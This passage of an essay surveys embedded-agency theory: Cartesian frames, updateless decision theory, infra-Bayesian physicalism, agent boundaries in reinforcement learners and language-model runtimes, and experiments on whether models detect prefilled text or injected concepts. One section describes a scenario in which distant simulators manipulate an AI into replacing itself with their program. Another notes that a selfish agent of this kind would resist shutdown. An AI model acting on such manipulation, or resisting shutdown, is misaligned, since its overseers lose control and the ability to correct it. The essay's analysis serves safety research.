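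### Observing and controlling

An agent can ensure a fact if one of its options makes the fact true in every environment, and can prevent the fact if one of its options makes it false in every environment. The fact is controllable if the agent can do both. In the umbrella table, the robot controls whether it has the umbrella but not whether it rains.

No fact can be both observable and controllable in a frame that has at least one environment. To prove this, suppose a fact is controllable, so that option $a_1$ ensures it and option $a_0$ prevents it. If the fact were also observable, the agent would have an option that did the same as $a_0$ when the fact was true and the same as $a_1$ when it was false. Under that option, the fact would be false if it was true and true if it was false, which is a contradiction. For example, the robot would have to carry the umbrella if and only if it left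 the umbrella behind.

This matters for agents that can tamper with their inputs. If a robot can make its camera report green, or prevent it from reporting green, whatever the lamp does, then the robot controls the report, so the report can't be one of its observations in that frame. The robot's own choice can't be one either. This rules out the situation in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent knew in advance which bill it would take.

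The result also suggests a direction of time, because the environment has to settle an observable fact independently of the agent's choice. A chess player can't make her first move depend on her opponent's reply. After that move, she has a new frame with fewer options, in which the reply is observable when she chooses her second move.

We can also add to the umbrella table an environment in which a meteor hits the Earth before anyone builds the robot, so that every option leads to the same world. The robot then no longer controls whether it has an umbrella, because no option guarantees one if the meteor strikes. It can still ensure that it has an umbrella if there is no meteor. The strike counts as observable, even though the robot would never exist to notice it, because the robot can trivially "respond" to the strike in any way when all its options have the same result. A frame can therefore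 represent a world without the agent, as AIXI's critics wanted, but an "observable" event need not be one the agent could detect.

### How an agent could learn its own frame

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes a Cartesian frame as a dualistic division of the world in which the agent is still embedded. This is fair for outcomes, since each cell of the frame's table contains a whole world, including the agent's body. But the world has only one actual history, in which the agent takes one option in one environment. The other cells describe what would have happened otherwise, and physical law doesn't determine which alternatives count as the agent's options.

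A robot could try to discover its options by experiment, carrying the umbrella on some days and not on others, and comparing the results. It would need records of those days and a way to update its beliefs on them. A frame doesn't provide a way to update, because it describes what an agent could do, not what it should believe, and assigns no probabilities to environments or worlds. The robot could treat each possible frame as a hypothesis, much as Bensinger's agents treat bridges, but it would have to add the likelihoods itself.

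Markov blankets include probabilities but raise a similar difficulty. To test whether the nerve separates the lamp from the memory, someone needs readings of all three. A neuroscientist can take these from outside, but a robot studying itself would have to store its instrument's readings in its own memory. It could check its camera with a second camera, and the second with a third, but each check would already rely on some record as evidence.

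## Theories that need no bridge to the senses

A robot has to settle which of its records count as evidence only if it uses evidence to revise its beliefs. In August 2009, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* described an agent that never revises its beliefs and uses no bridge hypothesis. The agent uses its prior alone to choose its response to every possible input, an approach now called updateless decision theory. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel described an agent that also chooses its responses in advance without a bridge hypothesis, and they added a way for it to find itself in a world by looking for its own program.

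### Choosing a response to every input

Dai asks readers to imagine being the decision program $S$ of an AI. The program receives a string of bits $X$, which holds all the AI's memories and sensory data, and returns a string $Y$. Dai treats the physical universe as a larger program that runs $S$ somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program the universe is, so it has a prior over many possible programs and a utility for each way they could run. For each string $S$ could return, the agent works out how those programs would run, then returns the string with the highest expected utility.

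Dai's first version chose the output for each input separately, and he corrected this in 2010. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the corrected rule as a choice between whole maps $f$ from inputs to outputs:

$$f^*=\arg\max_f\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here $E$ is a possible history of how the programs run, $U(E)$ is its utility, and $M(f,E)$ is the probability of that history if the agent follows $f$. When the agent receives $X$, it returns $f^*(X)$.

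Take the robot with the lamp again, with the same 90% for a sound camera and 10% for overwriting. Suppose it must guess the lamp's colour from its record and scores 1 for a correct guess. It has four maps to choose from:

| Map from record to guess | Green lamp, sound (45%) | Red lamp, sound (45%) | Green lamp, overwriting (5%) | Red lamp, overwriting (5%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
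| Guess what the record says | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | .95 |
| Always guess green | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | .50 |
| Always guess red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | .50 |
| Guess the opposite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | .05 |

The robot picks the first map. When it finds the record "green", it guesses green, as a robot that had conditioned on the record would, but it never calculates that green is now 91% likely. Dai points out that such an agent can ignore any world that never runs $S$ on the input it has received and doesn't otherwise depend on its output, so it doesn't need to set that world's probability to zero.

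The two kinds of agent act differently when a response to one input affects what happens after another. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the standard example, counterfactual mugging, in March 2009. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. With a perfect predictor, a map that pays is worth \$4,950 on average and a map that refuses is worth nothing. An agent that has updated on heads sees only a loss of \$100, so it refuses. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that agents following either of the usual decision theories refuse here, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Even with a poor predictor, paying is the better policy as long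 as it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

### What is left of the input

In 2014 Rob Bensinger suggested that Dai's theory might make bridges unnecessary by "doing away with updatable hypotheses altogether". He called it the only candidate he knew of, but wrote in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* that he didn't understand it well enough to say how it bore on the problem.

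He seems to have been right about the certainty of the data. The string $X$ only selects an entry in the map and never becomes a belief. If an intruder changed "red" to "green" overnight, the world in which that happened runs $S$ on "green", and that world had its weight from the start. The theory can also represent the pill that rewrites a robot's program. One of the possible worlds runs $S$ until the robot swallows the pill and another program afterwards. So the robot, unlike AIXI, can compare a map in which it takes the pill with one in which it doesn't.

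Dai's theory still has a fixed format, since $X$ and $Y$ are strings and someone has to choose how to encode them. A more serious problem is that a program calls a subroutine at a definite line with a definite input, but a physical world has no lines of code to mark where that happens. Someone therefore has to say which events in a robot's circuits amount to running $S$ on $X$, which is much the same question that Alex Flint asked about gears and pulleys. Dai lets the agent consider programs that never call $S$ but contain something logically equivalent to it. This widens the search but gives no test for whether a piece of matter is running $S$ or its equivalent. He lists translating preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs as a major open problem.

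The prior must also supply everything the agent would otherwise learn. Even with ten bits of memory and two possible actions, the agent must compare $2^{1024}$ maps from memory states to actions. Demski and Garrabrant raise a separate worry about situations the agent has not foreseen.

### Sets of probabilities

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) starts from a broader problem with priors. Realizability fails for an agent smaller than its world, so the usual learning guarantees fail too. The paper therefore lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent then judges each action by its worst expected result over the set.

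Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if a coin lands heads. An agent that gives heads a probability of 50% expects to gain 10 cents, so it buys the ticket. Another agent has a set containing every probability from 30% to 70%, and it judges the bet by the worst one. At 30% it expects to lose 10 cents, so it doesn't buy. It has no view about which probability in its set is more likely, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

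In episode 14 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained why the agent shouldn't average over the set and go back to a single probability. Suppose a source gives out one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern that the agent could learn, but it knows nothing about the bits on odd days. If it treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses and a third of them turn out to be ones, none of its hypotheses is true. It may then fail to learn the pattern in the even bits too, because the weight of each hypothesis about the whole sequence also depends on how well it happens to predict the odd bits. A set that allows anything on odd days avoids this problem. As long as the real source is in the set, the agent does at least as well as it would in the set's worst case.

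This answers part of Soares's argument from size. The agent can have a true hypothesis about the world without simulating all of it, because it can describe the part it understands and leave the rest open. However, an agent that leaves a great deal open will be pessimistic, acting as if the worst possibility were true.

### Which programs a world runs

A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory covers both the physical state of the universe and the output of every program the agent might care about. It can describe the physical state in any terms, such as atoms or quantum fields. The agent may be unsure of both the physical state and the outputs, and its uncertainty about one can depend on the other. For example, before someone presses the last key to multiply two long numbers on a calculator, the agent may not know the product or what the screen will show, but it knows that the two will match.

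The bridge transform uses these connections to work out which programs a universe runs. Its principle is that a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Take a program that outputs 0 or 1 and a lamp that may depend on it:

| Lamp | Probability if the output is 1 | Probability if the output is 0 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
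| Green | .9 | .2 | .2 |
| Red | .1 | .8 | .1 |

The last column adds up to .3. That much of the probability could be the same whatever the program outputs, so the lamp leaves at most a 30% chance that nothing is running the program. Kosoy and Appel prove this in general. If $\phi(0)$ and $\phi(1)$ are the distributions over physical states for the two outputs, the greatest probability that the program isn't running is

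$$1-d_{TV}\big(\phi(0),\phi(1)\big)$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A lamp that always copied the output would make it certain that the universe runs the program. With the wire cut, the lamp would be no evidence that it does.

With many programs, the transform attaches to each physical state the set $\alpha$ of possibilities that the state leaves open, where each possibility answers all of mathematics' open questions at once. If every possibility in $\alpha$ gives the same output for a program, the universe has run that program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with $7\times 9$. If a universe left open whether the answer was 16 or 42, nobody in it could have typed $7\times 9$ into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

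Kosoy and Appel define $\alpha$ by requiring that any change to the programs' outputs that stays within $\alpha$ still leaves a belief that the original hypothesis allowed. This works only if the agent is really uncertain about the outputs. According to the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, applying the transform to an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would give the result that more or less every program is always running. The requirement also makes the result depend on the hypothesis's assumptions, and Kosoy and Appel leave open whether there is an objective fact about which programs a universe runs.

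### How the agent finds itself

Let $G$ be the agent's own program, which takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares what the universe described by the hypothesis would be like if $G$, given "red room", returned "raise the left hand" with what it would be like if $G$ returned "raise the right hand". If the two versions differ physically, something in the described universe is running $G$ on "red room", so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

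Nobody has to specify which camera or wire carries the agent's input. If a technician swaps two wires in Cai's eyes, a hypothesis about the swap already implies that Cai's program now receives yellow where it used to receive cyan. The body is whatever connects the program to the rest of the world, and a hypothesis need not contain a copy of the agent. This also lets the agent reason about its origins. A theory that explains why the agent exists, such as evolution, gains influence over the agent's choices. AIXI has no need for such an explanation because it takes its own existence for granted.

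A universe may run $G$ on both "red room" and "green room", and the agent then expects each to happen to some copy of it. But ten copies with the same history count for no more than one. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking how many copies there are if two servers run side by side, or if a single machine computes every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays. In UDASSA, by contrast, an extra copy may add weight.

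Kosoy and Appel nevertheless begin by fixing a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. The format is now part of the program's definition instead of the machine's physical boundary. This is an improvement because the same program can run with any camera. But it doesn't help a robot take in a new kind of observation, since a program that accepts it is no longer $G$.

Kosoy and Appel's theory also restores trust in memory. Under Dai's rule, an agent takes responsibility for every copy of itself, including one started with fabricated memories. Kosoy and Appel think no agent could be sure of learning anything under that rule. Their agent counts a copy's action as its own only if the universe also ran $G$ on every earlier stage of the history that the copy remembers, and if any computer it consulted was working properly. If the traveller to Shangri-La came by sea and the guardians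 gave her memories of the mountains, nothing ever ran her program on the mountain road, so she treats what she does next in that case as outside her control. It seems to follow that a traveller who remembers mountains should bet as though she had really seen them, even though she would have the same memories either way. Kosoy and Appel describe this part of the theory as tentative.

### What a bridge costs

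Kosoy and Appel justify this machinery mainly by the length of the hypotheses an agent needs without it. An agent with a fixed channel has to add a bridge rule to the laws of physics to predict its data, and Kosoy and Appel think the rule is probably longer than the laws. A preference for simple hypotheses is then much less useful, because the true hypothesis isn't simple.

The extra length matters little for Solomonoff's predictor, which makes up for a thousand-bit handicap after about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel argue that it can matter much more for an agent that acts. If an agent earns a reward only when it enters the right password, a password of 20 binary digits may take it a million attempts, although it is missing only 20 bits of information.

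They also argue that a fixed channel distorts an agent's judgment of which hypotheses are simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, and every pixel goes black. "When all the pixels are black, the strength of electromagnetism changes" is a short addition to a hypothesis about pixels, so an agent with a fixed channel has to take it fairly seriously. A physicalist agent gives it almost no weight, because adding it to a theory of physics would require a very long description of the camera in terms of particles.

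The same distortion could leave an agent open to manipulation, an idea Kosoy credits to Paul Christiano. Intelligent beings in another universe with simple laws might work out that people here are building a powerful AI, and might want to influence it. They could simulate everything the AI would see and write the results somewhere very easy to describe, such as the spins of certain particles. The AI would then have two explanations of its data. Either it is in our world and receives the data through a long, arbitrary bridge rule, or it is reading the simulators' output through a short one. If the second explanation is 100 bits shorter, it is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as probable.

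Up to this point the simulation has matched reality, so no observation has contradicted it. Then the simulators make it diverge, so that something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with a program they designed, and something terrible happens if it doesn't. The AI makes the switch and the prediction fails, but by then the new program is in charge. Kosoy thinks an AI that only makes forecasts would also be at risk, since one well-chosen false forecast could lead people to do something irreversible.

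The comparison depends on the total length of each hypothesis. The simulation hypothesis has to describe the other universe as well as the place where its inhabitants put their output. If they simulate a million different AIs, it needs about 20 more bits to pick out this one. Nobody can calculate either total, so the 100 bits are an illustration, and the argument seems better as a reason to distrust long bridges than as a forecast. Kosoy and Appel claim only that the simulation would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the truth if the true hypothesis didn't need extra bits to describe a bridge. They don't claim that their own agent is immune.

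An agent with a fixed channel might also come to reason like a physicalist by itself, if "the universe runs my program on these inputs" is among its hypotheses. AIXI can't do this, because it is uncomputable and has no finite program to look for. Kosoy later told Filan that an agent with access to a suitable computer might manage it, which would remove some of the advantage of starting as a physicalist. A physicalist agent can likewise represent a world with a real Cartesian boundary, though it gives such worlds a low prior probability. Kosoy and Appel prove that in the basic case it then evaluates policies exactly as the standard theory does.

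### The monotonicity principle

A physicalist agent's loss depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. The agent can therefore care about a person it never observes, by caring about the computation that person carries out. In the theory's original version, however, running more programs can never increase the agent's loss, a restriction Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle.

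If an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green one, the principle requires

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red})\ge L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{green})\ge L(\text{both})$$

where $L$ is the loss. Even if the red room is a torture chamber, seeing it can't be worse than seeing nothing. For a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy is never unwelcome, which also makes such an agent hard to shut down. An unselfish one can't regard any world as worse than an empty one.

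The principle holds because the bridge transform can establish that a universe runs a program but never that it doesn't. A more detailed description of the same universe might reveal computations that the coarser one missed. Suppose an agent would lose 10 if a program for a suffering mind ran, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the agent does, the possibilities it considers include one in which the program is running below the level its physics describes. The worst case is therefore a loss of 10 for every action, so its preference against the program running has no effect on its choices.

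People do have preferences of this kind. Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses, including that humans are imperfect physicalists and that the formalism is simply wrong. They add that an AI that adopted this altered form of a person's values would usually still do nearly what the person wanted, because it would go badly wrong only when choosing between total destruction and something even worse, or when creating several separate worlds. This is only modestly reassuring, because the first is a choice people would most want the AI to get right. A year after publication, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

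*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform. This transform starts from the possibilities, among those the original transform allows, in which physics determines as little as possible about the programs. It keeps only what it needs to make these into a consistent hypothesis. The agent can then conclude that the universe isn't running a particular program, and can prefer that it not run. Kosoy and Appel considered a cruder version in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. An agent that reasons this way from a coarse description may conclude that no program for a suffering mind is running, and a finer description may later show that one was.

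Another odd consequence, which the revision doesn't change, is that the agent doesn't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. A robot that valued tidy rooms in this way would be as willing to simulate a tidy room as to clean a real one. This is uncomfortably close to the delusion box, although the robot would not be deceiving itself.

### Knowing one's own program

The rule "I am wherever $G$ is running" replaces every bridge hypothesis, and the agent never doubts it. This makes it something like a bridge axiom, though a much safer one than a fixed colour code, because changes to the wiring can't make it false. The rule can still become false if the program changes. If radiation flips a bit in the robot's processor, for example, the machine may go on running a program slightly different from $G$, and according to the rule, the agent is no longer there. The rule also doesn't help those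 who have no exact program to look for, such as people.

An agent can in principle get hold of its own program by quining, a long-known trick for writing a program that can reproduce its own text. Kosoy and Appel at first left uncertainty about one's own source code for later work, but they suggested in a note added afterwards that quining may make that work unnecessary.

There is no practical algorithm for such an agent. Kosoy and Appel proved their results for finite sets of programs and physical states, and they left open the choice of a natural simplicity prior. They did not prove a bound on how much the agent loses while it learns, though Kosoy expects one to hold in easy cases, such as when a harmless experiment would reveal which universe the agent is in. The agent's choices are uncomputable under a prior like Solomonoff's, and they take an enormous amount of computation even under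 a version limited to short, fast programs. Kosoy told Filan of preliminary results suggesting that sets of probabilities needn't make planning much harder in small environments with a known number of states, but those results concern agents that still have a fixed channel.

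## Where the line is drawn in learning agents and language-model systems

In 2019 the computer scientist Nan Jiang pointed out, in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, that one can describe the same learning program with the line between agent and environment in several places. These programs use reinforcement learning, so they learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Unlike Kosoy and Appel's physicalist agents, they run on real computers, and they all have a fixed channel, but where that channel ends depends partly on how one describes the program.

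### One program, several boundaries

A program that learns to play Atari games usually shrinks each screen image before using it. We can count the shrinking as part of the agent, which then observes the full image, or as part of the environment, which then supplies a small one. The program runs the same way under both descriptions, but the optimal value function $Q^*(s,a)$, which many programs aim to learn, is in general different for each boundary. This function gives the total reward an ideal player can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less.

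Proven guarantees can change too. In Jiang's smallest example, a machine meets situation A or B with equal probability and has only one action, which earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The machine can't tell the situations apart, and its only candidate value function assigns 0.5 to both. With unlimited data, a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least $v^*-2\sqrt{e}$ in this case, where $v^*$ is the best possible average and $e$ is the candidate's mean squared error.

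| Where the line is | True value | Error $e$ | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A and B merge | 1 in A, 0 in B | .25 | −.5 |
| After A and B merge | .5 | 0 | .5 |

The machine earns 0.5 on average under either description, but the first guarantee is worthless because rewards are never below 0. Realizability, which here means that the true value function is among the candidates, holds in the second row but not the first.

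At one extreme, the state includes the game computer's whole memory. The game's "random" events come from a generator stored there, so a player who could observe it could predict them all. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate planners with this kind of access, and Jiang shows that such demonstrations can be useless to a learner that sees less. Suppose each turn offers a choice between a safe payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 for correctly guessing a coin flip. A player who can read the generator bets every time and always wins. A learner that copies this player also bets every time, but it has to guess, so it averages 0.5. It never sees the player take the safe payment, so the demonstrations can't teach it to do so.

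Jiang's remedy is to state a theorem's assumptions using only the numbers that the program's candidate functions assign to its data, averaged over data it could naturally collect. These numbers are the same wherever one draws the line. This works because all of Jiang's boundaries lie along a single path from the game to the learning rule, like the eye, nerve and cortex between a lamp and a memory, and nothing in the examples reaches the program's stored numbers by another route. A learner therefore doesn't need the line in one particular place, but Jiang's argument gives no reason to think it can do without a channel from the world.

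Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the division between actions and observations can also move during learning, as an agent's control and understanding grow. For example, a robot learning to use its arm might at first only observe where its hand goes, and later decide where to move it.

### Agents and environments that can change places

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define both sides by the interface between them. The interface is a pair of finite sets, the actions $A$ and the observations $O$, with at least two members each. An agent $\lambda$ and an environment $e$ are then functions:

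$$\lambda:\mathcal{H}_{\ldots O}\to\Delta(A),\qquad e:\mathcal{H}_{\ldots A}\to\Delta(O)$$

The agent takes any history that ends in an observation and returns probabilities for the next action. The environment takes any history that ends in an action and returns probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the sets of actions and observations therefore turns every agent into an environment, and vice versa. Hutter's two Turing machines had the same symmetry until he added rewards.

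Abel, Bowling and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent exactly when it has both plasticity (its observations influence its actions) and empowerment (its actions influence its observations). They measure both in bits. Suppose Alice tosses a coin to choose each bit she writes, and Everett copies each bit. Over ten turns, Alice has 10 bits of empowerment and no plasticity, and Everett has the reverse, so neither would be an agent. If Everett sometimes miscopies and Alice reacts to his mistakes, each has some of both.

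However, they also prove that one side's plasticity always equals the other side's empowerment, so whenever one side meets the condition, the other does too. If a thermostat is an agent because it responds to a room and changes the room's temperature, the room is an agent as well. The criterion seems useful for recognizing a two-way interaction, but it can't identify which side is the agent.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, had argued a few months earlier that no measurement of agency is possible without a reference frame, a set of choices that the observer makes. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and biology, and argue that each requires such a choice:

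| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | What counts as inside it | A person with a stick, which may or may not be part of the person |
| It is the source of its actions | The variables in the causal model | A wall that "falls over" when a wrecking ball hits it |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20° and could have that as its goal |
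| It adapts | Which changes of behaviour count | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs |

The first row is weak evidence for the conclusion that Abel, Barreto and colleagues draw. A person weighs more with a stick than without it, but this doesn't make weight relative to a frame, because we have weighed two different things. They anticipate this objection and reply that their case also rests on the other three rows.

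Those rows show that people can disagree about the word "agent" while agreeing about the machine. But the choices are less arbitrary than Abel, Barreto and colleagues suggest. If someone opens a window, a working thermostat turns up the heating and a broken one does not, whatever goals an observer attributes to them. In physics, a change of reference frame also has exact rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's. Abel, Barreto and colleagues offer no such rules. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

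Even if they are right, the observer's frame doesn't affect how a machine learns. Whether an engineer counts a robot's camera as part of the robot or part of the room, the learning rule uses the same pixels.

### An agent made of cells

All of this work assumes an interface. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead ask when a world whose basic description includes no agents contains something that behaves as though it had an interface. Their world is a set of cells that all change by the same rule, with each cell depending only on nearby cells. One example is the Game of Life, in which a cell depends on its eight neighbours.

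An embedded agent consists of three regions of this world: input cells $X$, output cells $Y$ and cells $\Theta$ that hold its internal state. One function computes the output from the input and the internal state, and another updates the internal state. The physics of the world carries out both. The agent has a formal boundary if, for some number of steps $k$,

$$b^k(\Theta)=X$$

Here $b^k(\Theta)$ is the set of outside cells needed, along with the internal state, to work out the internal state $k$ steps later. If these are exactly the input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learner that observes part of a larger world.

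The condition is hard to meet. Suppose the internal state is a square of ten by ten cells in the Game of Life. The ring of 44 cells around the square can affect it within one step, so all 44 have to be inputs. If a designer meant the machine to read only four of them, the other 40 could still change its memory, just as heat can change a robot's. Over two steps, 96 surrounding cells can affect the square.

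Lewandowski and colleagues therefore derive the assumption of no other influence from physics, but their idea of input is very broad. A moving pattern that crashes into the square and scrambles the memory has to cross the ring first, so it counts as an observation, and the definition doesn't distinguish learning from damage. The definition also uses fixed sets of cells, so it doesn't follow a machine that moves. In the Game of Life, a glider that hits nothing eventually leaves any such region, much as Orseau and Ring's "heart" could move out of its original square.

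### Memory outside the agent

A machine can also keep part of its memory on the far side of its input channel. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artifact as an observation that guarantees an earlier one. For instance, a reader who always marks her place by folding the corner of a page, and who sees a folded corner, can be sure that she once saw that page unfolded. In symbols, $o$ is an artifact of $o'$ if, whenever the agent sees $o$ at time $t$, there is an earlier time $t'$ for which

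$$P(O_{t'}=o'\mid O_t=o)=1$$

An agent can provably shorten any history that contains an artifact by at least one observation without losing information about what it will observe next. For example, a reader who sees a folded page doesn't need to remember seeing it unfolded, because the fold implies that it once was.

To test whether machines benefit, they had simple reinforcement learners look for a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. In one version the shortest path to the goal was visible on the ground, and in the other it was not. The learners had between 16 and 576 adjustable weights for each action, and each condition had 30 runs from different random starting weights. With the path, learners with 16 weights collected more reward than learners with 64 weights without it. Without the path, learners with fewer than 256 weights could not reach the goal.

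In these learners, each weight multiplied one pixel, so a learner with fewer weights also received less of the image. This makes it hard to separate the effect of memory from the effect of visual input. However, the path also helped some neural networks that received the whole image regardless of their size.

A larger problem is that the experimenters drew the path, so it could guide the learner but did not record anything the learner had done. In a better test of memory, the learner left its own fading trail. The trail seemed to help learners of nearly every size, but the difference met the researchers' statistical standard only for those with 256 weights.

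In slides for a May 2026 talk, Martin argues briefly for calling such effects memory. If reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, and capacity can come only from the agent or the environment, then the environment must have supplied whatever capacity the agent lacked. The first premise is doubtful, because a signpost may reduce the total capacity the task takes.

These experiments don't move the agent's interface, because the trail reaches the agent as pixels through the same channel as everything else. Clark could count the trail as part of the agent's memory, as he counts Otto's notebook, and Hohwy could treat it as a reliable object in the outside world. The results fit either description. But a record stored outside the agent is exposed to wind, footprints and other people, and an agent that relies on the artifact's guarantee can't allow for the possibility that someone else made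 the artifact.

### The cut inside a language-model agent

Language-model agents keep most of their working memory in this exposed position. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Engineers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, called a runtime. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names the interface between the model and the runtime the Cartesian cut.

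Suppose a user asks for the cheapest train to Vienna. The runtime writes a prompt that contains the request, a list of available tools and any stored notes. The model continues the text with reasoning and a command to search a timetable. The runtime recognizes the command, checks that it is allowed, runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then continues the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the runtime's stopping rule applies. The model can affect the world only through text that the runtime can interpret, and it gets information about permissions, failures and past events only when the runtime includes it in the text.

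*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that this division makes several things easier:

- The model starts with a great deal of competence, because human writing records solutions that would be expensive to rediscover by trial and error.
- Tools can do the work they are best at. The model can write a calculation as a program, for example, and leave the arithmetic to the computer.
- Developers can log every command, restrict tools and run risky code in isolation, often without retraining the model.

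The narrow interface in a language-model agent causes several problems. In a brain, signals about uncertainty, effort and bodily state reach the systems that choose actions without first being put into words. In a language-model agent, someone has to decide which of these signals matter and how to write them down. Small changes in the format of a prompt can change what the agent does, and a poor runtime can make a model look less able than it is. The model's written reasoning may also be plausible without accurately describing how it reached its decision. A model that has learned mostly from text may describe a plan fluently but predict the results of its actions poorly.

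These points draw on other researchers' findings about parts of the system. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* adds no experiment that varies the strength of the cut, and treats the best place for control as an open empirical question. It considers one alternative in which people keep all authority to act and use the model as an adviser, and another in which the model learns to handle memory, stopping and error recovery itself. The second could make the model more robust but harder to inspect. Training on the results of tool use already moves agents toward it, because the model learns behavior that engineers used to write into the runtime.

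Despite its name, this cut is in a different place from Hutter's boundary. It runs through the agent that the user deals with. The stored notes are part of the environment if we draw the line around the model alone, but part of the agent's memory if we also include the runtime. The computation is the same either way, as in Jiang's examples.

The three assumptions do not hold equally well for a text model. The input format is fixed, since even a new tool's readings reach the model as tokens from a vocabulary its developers chose before training. The tokens' arrival is also certain, in the sense that the network computes with whatever is in its text. But that text includes the model's own earlier replies, which the runtime can shorten or rewrite between steps. The model then has to infer how the text got there, like the robot that finds the word "green" in its memory.

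### Recognizing inserted text

Developers can write part of a model's reply and let the model continue from there, a technique called prefilling. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used prefilling to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can recognize words they did not choose. In one example, Lindsey inserted "bread" as a reply where it made no sense. Later in the conversation, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, said the word was an accident.

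The model might have noticed that the word was out of place, as any reader would. A network represents a concept as a pattern of activity, and researchers can add such a pattern artificially. Lindsey therefore repeated the test, adding the pattern for "bread" just before the inserted word. The visible text was the same as before, but the model now accepted the word as its own and as intentional. So its answer depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared.

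A reader in the LessWrong discussion *emergent introspective awareness in large language models* found this puzzling because they understood that a model generates each reply separately. But when such a model processes a conversation, it has internal activity for every earlier position in the text, either saved or recomputed. That activity includes something like an expectation of what comes next, which the model can compare with the word that is actually there.

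This kind of check can show whether the model would have written a word, but not whether it did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance someone altered the text, that the model would have written "bread" once in 10,000 times, and that an intruder would insert it once in ten. If "bread" appears, the probability of tampering is $.001/(.001+.000099)$, or about 91%. But if the intruder chooses words exactly as the model would have, the probability stays at 1%. When an inserted word is the same as the one the model would have produced, all later computation is the same too, so no question put to the model could reveal the difference.

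Any test of this ability therefore depends heavily on what the experimenters insert. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a test in which Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is told there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the beginning of its answer. It has to finish the answer, look for signs such as a sudden change of style, and give a verdict. A careful human reader could use the same signs, so a correct verdict would not by itself show that the model had consulted its internal state. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a similar question to eight models and, in its main prompts, requires them to answer immediately, without written reasoning. It compares their accuracy with 50%, the score a model would get by always claiming the text as its own if inserted text and the model's own text count equally.

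Lindsey's best-known experiment alters the network but not the text. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it noticed one. Lindsey then added the activity pattern for one of 50 randomly chosen words to the network's activity. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection, identified the concept and did so before using the word itself. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best settings. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the standard Claude models falsely reported one.

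The same injections did not increase the model's yes answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that they had not simply made it more inclined to say yes. The explanation in the prompt seems to have mattered more. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection experiment in large open-source models and found that the models can often tell that something is wrong without being able to say what. They tend to guess common, concrete things such as an apple. When Lindsey tested a version of Claude without any injection, "apple" was also one of its most common false reports. A correct report of tampering may therefore reflect only a general sense that something is abnormal, which could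 alert a model to a problem but would not help it reconstruct what its state had been.

An injection resembles what Everett did to Alice's tape, because it changes the network's internal state without adding a symbol to its input. None of Alice's hypotheses could represent such a change. A language model with a fixed input format can describe one and sometimes detect it, so an agent with a fixed format can still notice some things that happen outside its input channel. But the injection alters the same network that reports it, and strong injections could disrupt the distinction between thought and perception. After Lindsey injected "dust" at high strength, the model reported a faint speck of dust, as though it had seen one.
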